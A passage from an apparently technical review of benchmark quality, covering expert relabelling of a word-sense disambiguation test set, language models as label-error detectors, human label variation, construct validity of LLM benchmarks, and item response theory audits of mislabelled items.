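Three professional lexicographers reviewed the flagged items. They saw each word in context with all its WordNet senses, but not the existing label or one another's choices. Besides choosing a sense, they could answer that no sense applied, that WordNet's senses were inadequate or that the sentence was defective. A sense became the new gold label if at least two lexicographers chose it.

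| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| At least two chose the same new sense | 211 |
| At least two confirmed the old label | 96 |
| Removed because at least two could not answer | 27 |
| Removed because no two agreed | 29 |

Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about American companies buying stakes in auctioned oil fields, "field" was labeled as enclosed farmland. In another, about talks that had gone on "for the past week", "week" was labeled as a week that starts on Sunday. All three lexicographers chose a different sense in both cases.

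### One set of answers, three sets of labels

The table shows accuracy on the 4,861 items that remain in lexEN. The first four systems are language models, which chose from a numbered list of senses without training on the benchmark. BEM, ESCHER, ConSeC and SANDWiCH are supervised systems, which learned from labelled sentences. The last row shows a rule that always picks the most frequent sense.

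| System | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | lexEN labels | Change at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2% | 81.0% | 82.7% | +1.7 |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% | −0.9 |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% | +0.7 |
| ESCHER | 77.7% | 80.8% | 81.4% | +0.6 |
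| BEM | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.7% | +0.4 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.6% | +0.3 |

The last correction changed 211 of the 4,861 labels, so it could raise a system's score by at most 4.3 points. GPT-5.5 had 190 answers newly marked right and 5 newly marked wrong, which raised its score by (190 − 5) / 4,861, or 3.8 points. ConSeC had almost as many answers re-marked, but 113 became right and 79 became wrong, so its score rose by only 0.7 points.

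Philippov and colleagues re-scored eleven systems, and SANDWiCH came first under the 2017 labels but sixth under both later sets. The 2022 revision alone was enough to cause that drop, and Maru and colleagues made it before any of these language models came out. However, the 2022 labels were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Memorisation cannot explain the models' gains between the 2022 labels and the latest set, because a model that repeated the old labels would have lost marks.

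GPT-5.5's 95.6% was the best score among 57 models, but the top three are statistically tied. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.9. Its 0.7-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is significant on its own, but not after correcting for three comparisons. Each of the three is the best language model under a different one of the three sets of labels.

### What the flagging method favours

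A label could change only if most of the GPT-5.5 variants had disagreed with it. GPT-5.5 could therefore lose few marks from the corrections, while the older systems lost marks wherever they had given the label that the lexicographers rejected. If GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer as a label, that label is probably still in the benchmark and the answer is still marked correct.

The selection also distorts scores on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 got 66.1% of these right, or about 203. That includes 190 of the 211 items with new labels, which leaves only about 13 of the 96 whose labels the lexicographers kept. Its score on these "hard" items mostly reflects how often the lexicographers replaced the old label, so it is a poor measure of how well the model handles difficult words.

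Philippov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two checks. The first is that models not used in the flagging also gained, including Claude Fable 5, which came out afterward and gained 3.3 points. The corrections are therefore unlikely to reflect only GPT-5.5's peculiarities, but the leading models' answers are far from independent. On the 307 items, the average kappa was 0.79 between two models and 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer. In one case, all three leading models repeated an old label that the lexicographers unanimously rejected.

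The second check measured how often five other model families disputed the 4,554 labels that nobody had reviewed. All five rejected the label on 0.35% of items, and at least four did on 1.1%. These rates are low, but they don't include errors that the models share. A better control would have been for the lexicographers to review a random sample of unflagged items. If they had reviewed 300 and changed none, the error rate among unflagged items would probably be below 1%. The study has no such sample, but its authors plan to collect one.

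The review screen may have influenced the lexicographers too. It highlighted senses that the earlier annotators or the models had suggested as plausible, without showing where each came from. The lexicographers were told that the right answer might not be among them, but nobody measured whether the highlighting affected their choices.

### Relabelling the training data

Retraining older systems gives stronger evidence that the language models' labels are good. The three older systems, BEM, ESCHER and ConSeC, learn from SemCor, which has 226,036 labelled words. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor, which changed 21.3% of the labels, and then retrained the systems with no other changes. The table gives their accuracy before and after.

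| System | Against the 2017 test labels | Against the 2022 test labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% → 81.1% | 77.2% → 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% → 82.4% | 79.3% → 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% → 84.1% | 82.3% → 87.6% |

Even if the systems only learned to imitate GPT-5.5, that could raise their scores against the 2017 labels only if GPT-5.5's choices were closer to those human judgements than SemCor's labels were. Unlike in the RVL-CDIP experiment, the test labels came from people who had no part in correcting the training labels. Labels from a second model, Gemma 4 31B, produced similar gains. Nobody checked the changes individually, so the result does not show that every replaced label was wrong.

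WordNet generally lists a word's most common sense first. SemCor's annotators chose the first sense 73.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.5. After retraining, the systems improved by 12 to 18 points on test items whose gold label was another sense and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on those labeled with the first sense. The annotators had probably chosen the first sense too often, and the older systems had learned to do the same.

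### Wrong labels and distinctions that experts cannot apply

The lexicographers all chose the same sense on only 35.5% of the 363 flagged items, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.537. One reason is that WordNet separates senses that a sentence often doesn't distinguish. When a newspaper quotes a scientist with "says", the verb could mean "express in words", "utter aloud" or "state as one's opinion or judgement". One lexicographer noted that nothing in the text proved the scientist had spoken aloud.

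If senses are too finely divided, merging the closest ones should make experts agree more often. Philippov and colleagues regraded the same choices using their own merged senses, called Glite, and three public schemes. The accuracy column shows the average accuracy of the three leading models on the 307 retained items.

| Senses | Kappa between lexicographers | Accuracy of leading models |
|---|---|---|
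| WordNet, unmerged | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| Glite | 0.740 | 87.0% |
| CSI | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| WordNet supersenses | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| WordNet Domains | 0.575 | 81.2% |

Some of this improvement is automatic, because merging labels can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. To measure this effect, Philippov and colleagues also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes as Glite's. Random merging raised accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average and kappa by 0.09, while Glite raised accuracy by 19 to 22 points and kappa by 0.20. About half the improvement therefore comes from having fewer labels, and the rest from merging senses that people and models confuse.

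The choice of scheme matters because most of the researchers work for Glite, a company that uses these merged senses in a product for language learners, and Glite's scheme gives the highest figures in both columns. The researchers disclose this interest. The public schemes all give results in the same direction, so the general finding does not depend on Glite, although the 87% figure does. One of the three lexicographers is also a co-author, but the voting rule prevented any reviewer from setting a label alone.

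With unmerged senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers significantly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another (kappa 0.55 against 0.60). With Glite's merged senses, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. On the full test set, the last correction raised GPT-5.5's score by 3.8 points with unmerged senses and 1.3 points with merged ones. About two thirds of the original gain therefore came from choices between senses that Glite treats as the same.

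The 211 changes therefore include both corrected errors and items on which experts disagree. The label on the auctioned oil fields was wrong by any reasonable reading, and three experts independently replaced it with the same sense. When experts disagree, the majority's choice may depend only on who was on the panel. Suppose 60% of all lexicographers would choose one sense of a word and 40% another. A panel of three would choose the first sense by majority about 65% of the time, and two such panels would disagree on about 46% of items like this. The old label may then be no worse than the new one. Better annotators would not solve this problem, but merging the senses or accepting both would.

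Other items have no correct option. In a sentence wishing that politicians were "mute", the only sense available was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. All three lexicographers declined to choose it, and the item was removed from the benchmark. An ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish between these cases because in each one the model disagrees with the gold label.

### Language models as detectors of label errors

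Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had already used language models to search for errors in four datasets about factual consistency. Each item pairs a source text with a generated one, and the label records whether the generated text is consistent with the source. The researchers combined the answers of GPT-4 and PaLM2 to 160 items from each dataset. Two of them then judged every item on which the models disagreed with the label, without seeing the label or the models' answer. They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

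Scoring against corrected labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 76% to 73%, and its rank by AUC fell from second to eighth of nine. Nahum and colleagues suggest that it had learned the annotators' tendency to mark texts as inconsistent. On the items with wrong labels, 58% of the texts were consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 judged only 36% consistent, about the same share as on the other items.

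The selection problem is more severe here than in lexEN. With only two possible labels, every correction replaces the label with the answer of the models used to flag it, so their combined accuracy had to rise by exactly the share of labels corrected. No one rechecked the items on which the models and the label agreed. Models outside the pair also gained, including Llama 3 (52% to 55%) and one version of Mistral (62% to 68%). The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the size of GPT-4's gain is not a fair measure of how much earlier tests underestimated its accuracy.

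Checking every item avoids this bias. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) did this for 275 items from FOLIO, a logical reasoning benchmark. Each item is either a short story or a conclusion about one, with a translation into first-order logic, a formal notation that a computer can check. Two reviewers trained in logic examined all the items without seeing the output of the models they later tested, and found errors in the translations of 117 items (42.5%). A separate label records whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given the story, and only 8.4% of these labels were wrong.

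The 42.5% is the share of stories with at least one mistranslated sentence, and a story averages six sentences. If each faulty story has only one faulty sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong. The errors are often clear-cut. The reviewers also found errors in 42 of 100 items from MALLS, a similar dataset. One MALLS sentence states that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula reverses the condition and means that every relaxing vacation includes both.

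Three language models scored 11 to 23 points higher on the corrected FOLIO, and their order did not change. Gemma 4 31B gained most, rising from 50.9% to 74.2%. Brunello and colleagues also corrected the list of logical symbols given to each model and reran the models with the new list, so some of the gain may come from clearer instructions.

Because people had checked the whole dataset, the researchers could measure what a model-led search would have missed. They had Gemma judge each original translation, and more than 97% of the roughly half it approved were correct. A reviewer who started with the items Gemma flagged as doubtful could bring the dataset to 90% accuracy by checking about 20% of it, compared with 76% in random order. Confident learning missed most of the bad labels in RVL-CDIP because its models had learned from them, whereas Gemma judged FOLIO's translations without being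 trained on them for the task. That comparison favours language models for finding bad labels, but the two tasks differ greatly, and a language model can still miss errors of the kind it tends to make itself.

### Keeping the disagreement

All these projects end with one gold label per item. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this is often a mistake and gives word senses as an example. Annotators sometimes disagree through inattention, but they also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous or several answers are plausible, and a majority vote discards that information. Plank recommends publishing every annotator's label and testing models against the spread of answers. As with hate speech, dataset builders must first decide whether they want annotators to follow one rule or give their own opinions.

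One way to score a model against the spread is cross-entropy. If a share pᵢ of annotators chose sense i and the model gives that sense a probability qᵢ, the score for the item is

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

and lower is better. Suppose two of three lexicographers choose sense A and one chooses sense B.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Correct against the majority | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
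| First | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | 1.54 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.60 | No | 0.78 |

The first two models have the same accuracy, and the third is marked wrong. But the third does better than the second on cross-entropy, because the second put almost all its probability on one answer to a question that experts disagree about. The lowest possible cross-entropy here is 0.64, the entropy of the lexicographers' answers. Plank also lists measures that compare a model with each annotator separately, or check whether it is least certain on the items where people disagree most.

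This approach suits a verb such as "says" better than the mislabelled oil fields, where keeping the old label as a minority view would only preserve a mistake. Plank accepts that errors should be separated from real variation but calls how to do so an open problem. Measuring the spread also requires many annotators. Philippov and colleagues released all their reviewers' choices, but they have only three for each flagged item and none for the rest. If lexicographers in general were evenly divided between two senses, a panel of three would still be unanimous a quarter of the time.

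## Language-model benchmarks: whether a test measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark's name can fit its contents badly even when every item has the right label. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems, and each gold label is a number that anyone can check. People cite GSM8K scores as evidence of "reasoning", but a model could score well because it reasons, because it reads carefully and is good at arithmetic, or because its training data included the problems. Names such as "reasoning", "knowledge" and "safety" are also much broader than "letter" or "invoice", so it is harder to say what a test of them should contain.

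### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as understanding language. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the world and has a room just for carrots. They do not object to benchmarks for well-defined tasks such as speech recognition, where researchers can compare the test with the task.

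Their main example for language is GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its builders informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and chose among them mostly on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The resulting tasks were all in English and dealt with single sentences or pairs of sentences, with little on negation or on what speakers imply. In 2021, Microsoft nevertheless described beating the human score on GLUE's successor as "an important milestone toward general AI".

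The museum comparison is weaker than it seems, because every test is finite. A poll of 1,000 voters can support a claim about a whole country if the pollsters know who the voters are and choose among them at random. A benchmark could likewise support a general claim if its builders defined the full range of relevant tasks and sampled from it systematically. GLUE's builders did neither, so the history of how they chose the tasks is stronger evidence than the museum comparison.

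*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A factor is a hidden quantity, estimated from the scores, that would explain why models that do well on one test also do well on others. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. A model's score on one of these benchmarks is therefore a fair guide to its scores on the rest, which is some evidence that the benchmarks measure something general. But if maths and knowledge scores rise and fall together, a high maths score is weak evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. The shared factor may also partly be skill at taking tests of this kind.

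### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers connect benchmarks with the abilities they name. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, one expert answered a fixed list of questions and another sorted the answers into standard categories.

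| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among articles that give one) | 47.8% |
| All items come from convenience samples | 12.3% |
| Some items come from convenience samples | another 27.0% |
| The test uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The article offers evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| The article uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

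A convenience sample consists of items that were easy to obtain. For example, a benchmark builder might reuse questions from AIME, a maths competition that forbids calculators. These questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not show how well a model handles larger numbers.

Two of the shares are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. The results give 12.3% and "another 27.0%" for convenience sampling, or 39% in total, but a later passage gives the total as 27.0%. The appendix lists 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, which would make the contested share 53%, not 47.8%. The experts also disagreed on some judgements. Two experts coded each of 46 articles, and their average agreement (kappa) was 0.52, which for a yes-or-no question corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time.

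The review can show what benchmark builders did and what they left out. If an article has no statistical tests, for example, readers can't tell whether a one-point lead is due to chance. The review can't show whether scores reflect the named ability, because that depends on how models behave on the items. A test may measure one reasonable version of a contested idea like "harmlessness" very well, and a test with a precise definition may still have poor items. The experts also judged that 435 articles made claims consistent with their own definitions and only 18 did not. Exaggerated claims may therefore arise mostly when other people quote the score under the benchmark's name.

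Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to illustrate their recommendations. Its builders wrote that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the score combines the two. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. They also suggest letting models answer with a formula that the scoring software evaluates, so that an arithmetic slip does not count as a failure of reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

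### How tests should correlate

Researchers can check whether a test measures the ability it is named after by comparing its scores with those from other tests. The scores should correlate strongly with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Psychologists since Campbell and Fiske (1959) have also varied the method of testing, because scores on two tests may correlate only because the tests share a format.

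Suppose researchers give many models a maths test and a history test, each in multiple-choice and free-answer versions. The table shows three possible sets of average correlations.

| Pair of tests | If the names fit | If one general ability drives all scores | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different format | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Different subject, same format | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
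| Different subject, different format | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

If one general ability drives all scores, the two maths tests agree with the history tests almost as well as with each other, so the correlations give no reason to call the ability mathematical. Checking only convergent validity would miss this, because the two maths tests still agree very well. If format matters most, a model's rank on a maths test depends more on how it handles multiple-choice questions than on its maths.

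### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports the largest comparison of this kind. The researchers ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks, covering areas such as bias and refusing harmful requests. They took each benchmark's stated purpose from the article that introduced it and grouped similar purposes under one name. For example, they labeled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as tests of "safety detection".

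They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored barely higher than the average model, and four on which rankings depended on the format of the answer. In bAbI, one of the latter four, the prompt instructed models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction could not answer these correctly, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

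The researchers correlated the models' rankings on the remaining 48 benchmarks. Capability tests with the same name correlated well with one another, but they often correlated just as well with capability tests that had a different name. Only the summarization tests were distinct from the rest. Among the safety tests, those for bias, refusal and safety detection often correlated weakly with others of the same name, and sometimes negatively. Either some of these tests are poor or their names cover several different things, such as bias against women and bias against an ethnic group, which need not go together.

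Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise a model for rejecting harmless ones. The researchers take this to show that the two kinds of test measure different things, as their names suggest. The strong inverse correlation could also mean that both measure a single trait, a general readiness to refuse, which raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

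Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (regression coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Tests that used a language model to grade free answers formed their own group, but most of them tested refusal, so it is hard to separate the effect of the grading from the effect of the subject. One refusal test helps to separate them because it used multiple-choice questions. Its rankings resembled those from other multiple-choice tests more than those from other refusal tests.

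BBQ is a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just reason badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies publish with a new model.

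Part of that gap may arise because the other bias tests agree poorly with most tests, including one another. However, for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the same check did not favour reasoning, knowledge or comprehension over the existing name, so it does not automatically reassign safety tests to a capability. This finding does not apply to BBQ's separate bias score.

### The effect of general ability

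The researchers acknowledge that their comparison of different concepts does not account for a general ability that affects most scores. Among children aged 4 to 16, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Model size could similarly make scores for different concepts correlate, since the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models tend to do better at almost everything.

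Other analyses have found a similarly dominant factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined frontier models and found that one factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, but covered only 19 models and five benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounted for almost 70%, but two more were larger than random data would produce. A dominant factor therefore doesn't rule out narrower abilities.

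Researchers can look for these with a partial correlation, which removes what two tests x and y share with general ability g:

r(xy without g) = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

Suppose two maths tests correlate at 0.85 with each other, a maths test and a history test correlate at 0.80, and every test correlates at 0.90 with general ability. The raw correlations look almost the same. After adjusting for general ability, the correlation between the maths tests is (0.85 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.21, and between maths and history it is −0.05. The maths tests share something beyond general ability that the history test lacks. The 56-benchmark study therefore shows only that raw rankings offer little evidence for separate abilities. Such abilities may still exist.

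### A proposal to account for model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate models' abilities from their size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. Scores on two tasks about looking up facts in a list correlated at 0.93, while scores on judging statements about sport and working out who is lying correlated at 0.11. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted.

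The usual factor model is

scores = L × abilities + error,

where L records how strongly each ability affects each task. Applied to these data, it produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and model size predicted almost half of the differences in that factor. Kearns suspects that such factors mostly stand in for size. The proposed "structured capabilities model" therefore makes each ability depend partly on size:

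ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder.

It also rescales the scores to follow an S-shaped curve that rises from the level of guessing towards 100%. With both changes, three factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, replaced the dominant one.

Kearns credits this improvement to the way the model separates size from ability, but it seems to come from the rescaling. A version with rescaled scores and no information about size gave nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). Including size did improve the fit after a penalty for complexity, but all three factors still correlated with size, so the proposal did not produce measures of ability independent of size.

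A good measure of ability should also predict performance on new tasks. Kearns left out each task in turn, trained on the lowest 80% of its scores and predicted the rest. The new model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, and it did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

People have to choose a name for each factor, even one that predicts well. Kearns describes an earlier study in which Burnell and colleagues named the largest factor "Comprehension". That factor covered factual knowledge, summarizing and common sense, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The name could therefore mislead readers, just as a benchmark's name can.

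### Item response theory

Comparing total scores cannot reveal which items are at fault. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people, estimates a model's ability and the properties of each item together. In a common version, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. For an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5, a weak model with θ = −0.5 has a 12% chance and a strong one with θ = 1.5 has an 88% chance. Researchers search for the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

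*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* checked its rankings with a simpler item response model that gives every item the same discrimination. For pairs of one reasoning test and one knowledge test, it predicted held-out answers once with a single ability per language model and once with a separate ability for each test. Separate abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011 on average, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning tests. The individual answers therefore gave no more reason than the rankings did to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate.

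Item response theory can also help to find wrong labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with two more properties:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here c is the chance that a very weak model matches the gold label, for instance by guessing, and d is the chance that an extremely strong model does. For a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, strong models tend to choose the correct answer and be marked wrong, so d falls towards 0. The table applies the formula to a question with four options, again with a = 2 and b = 0.5.

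| Gold label | c | d | Weak model matches it | Strong model matches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.25 | 1 | 34% | 91% |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 22% | 3% |

An item that weak models pass more often than strong ones may be mislabelled, because the success rate on a correctly labelled item rises with ability, even when the item is hard.

### An audit of seven benchmarks

Land and Bikel tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three contain factual or maths questions: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. In the other four, the task is to identify the best of several responses to a prompt. Developers use these four to evaluate reward models, which score responses during the training of other models.

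They first removed items on which every generative model gave the same answer and items whose most common answer was tied or invalid, which left 19,164. They then estimated each model's ability from items that were consistent with the overall ranking of the models. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted every item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the 874 items that d = 0 explained better.

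Of the flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was defensible), compared with 3% of unflagged items. When Land and Bikel excluded subjective items and ranked the rest by how strongly the method flagged them, 95% of the top 200 were mislabelled.

A simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them, did nearly as well, with 91.5% in the top 200. Flagging also misses many bad items. If the 3% applies to all 18,290 unflagged items, about 550 of them are mislabelled or subjective, compared with about 710 of the flagged ones. Flagging would then have found just over half of the total.

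These percentages depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, because people could not feasibly check all the items. GPT-5.4 judged whether each label was right, using arguments for and against it from strong models. This favours the method, since the verdicts and the flags both depend on strong models' judgments. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but strong models may share mistakes. Land and Bikel also read the top flagged items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

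Many of the errors came from rules that benchmark builders applied automatically. In the hardest chat section of RM-Bench, the gold answer is short and the alternative is a detailed response with mistakes the builders inserted. The method flagged 32% of these items, compared with under 1% of the GSM8K items. A detailed response with a small flaw may still be more useful than a very short one, so the label sometimes rewards brevity more than quality. Other errors carried over from older benchmarks, and some items had duplicate options or no single best answer.

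A flagged item needs review before its label is changed. GPQA's questions come from experts, and two other experts had to answer each one correctly before it entered the benchmark, yet the method flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions that Land and Bikel analysed. Land and Bikel suggest that weak models were guessing while strong models chose the same plausible wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a wrong label. The method also can't assess an item that every model gets wrong, so they had to inspect by hand the 27 items on which no generative model's answer matched the gold label.

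Item response theory is less suited to finding a test that consistently measures something other than what its name says. If every gold label on a test of "helpfulness" favoured the longer response, models that prefer long responses would receive high ability estimates and few items would look suspicious. Estimating one ability across seven benchmarks reduces this risk, because a labelling rule peculiar to one benchmark then conflicts with results on the others, but it does not help if all the benchmarks reward the same irrelevant quality.

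On the benchmarks that compare responses, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, while other reward models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the labels, its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, or it may have learned the same rules of thumb that produced the labels. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers have not released the training data.
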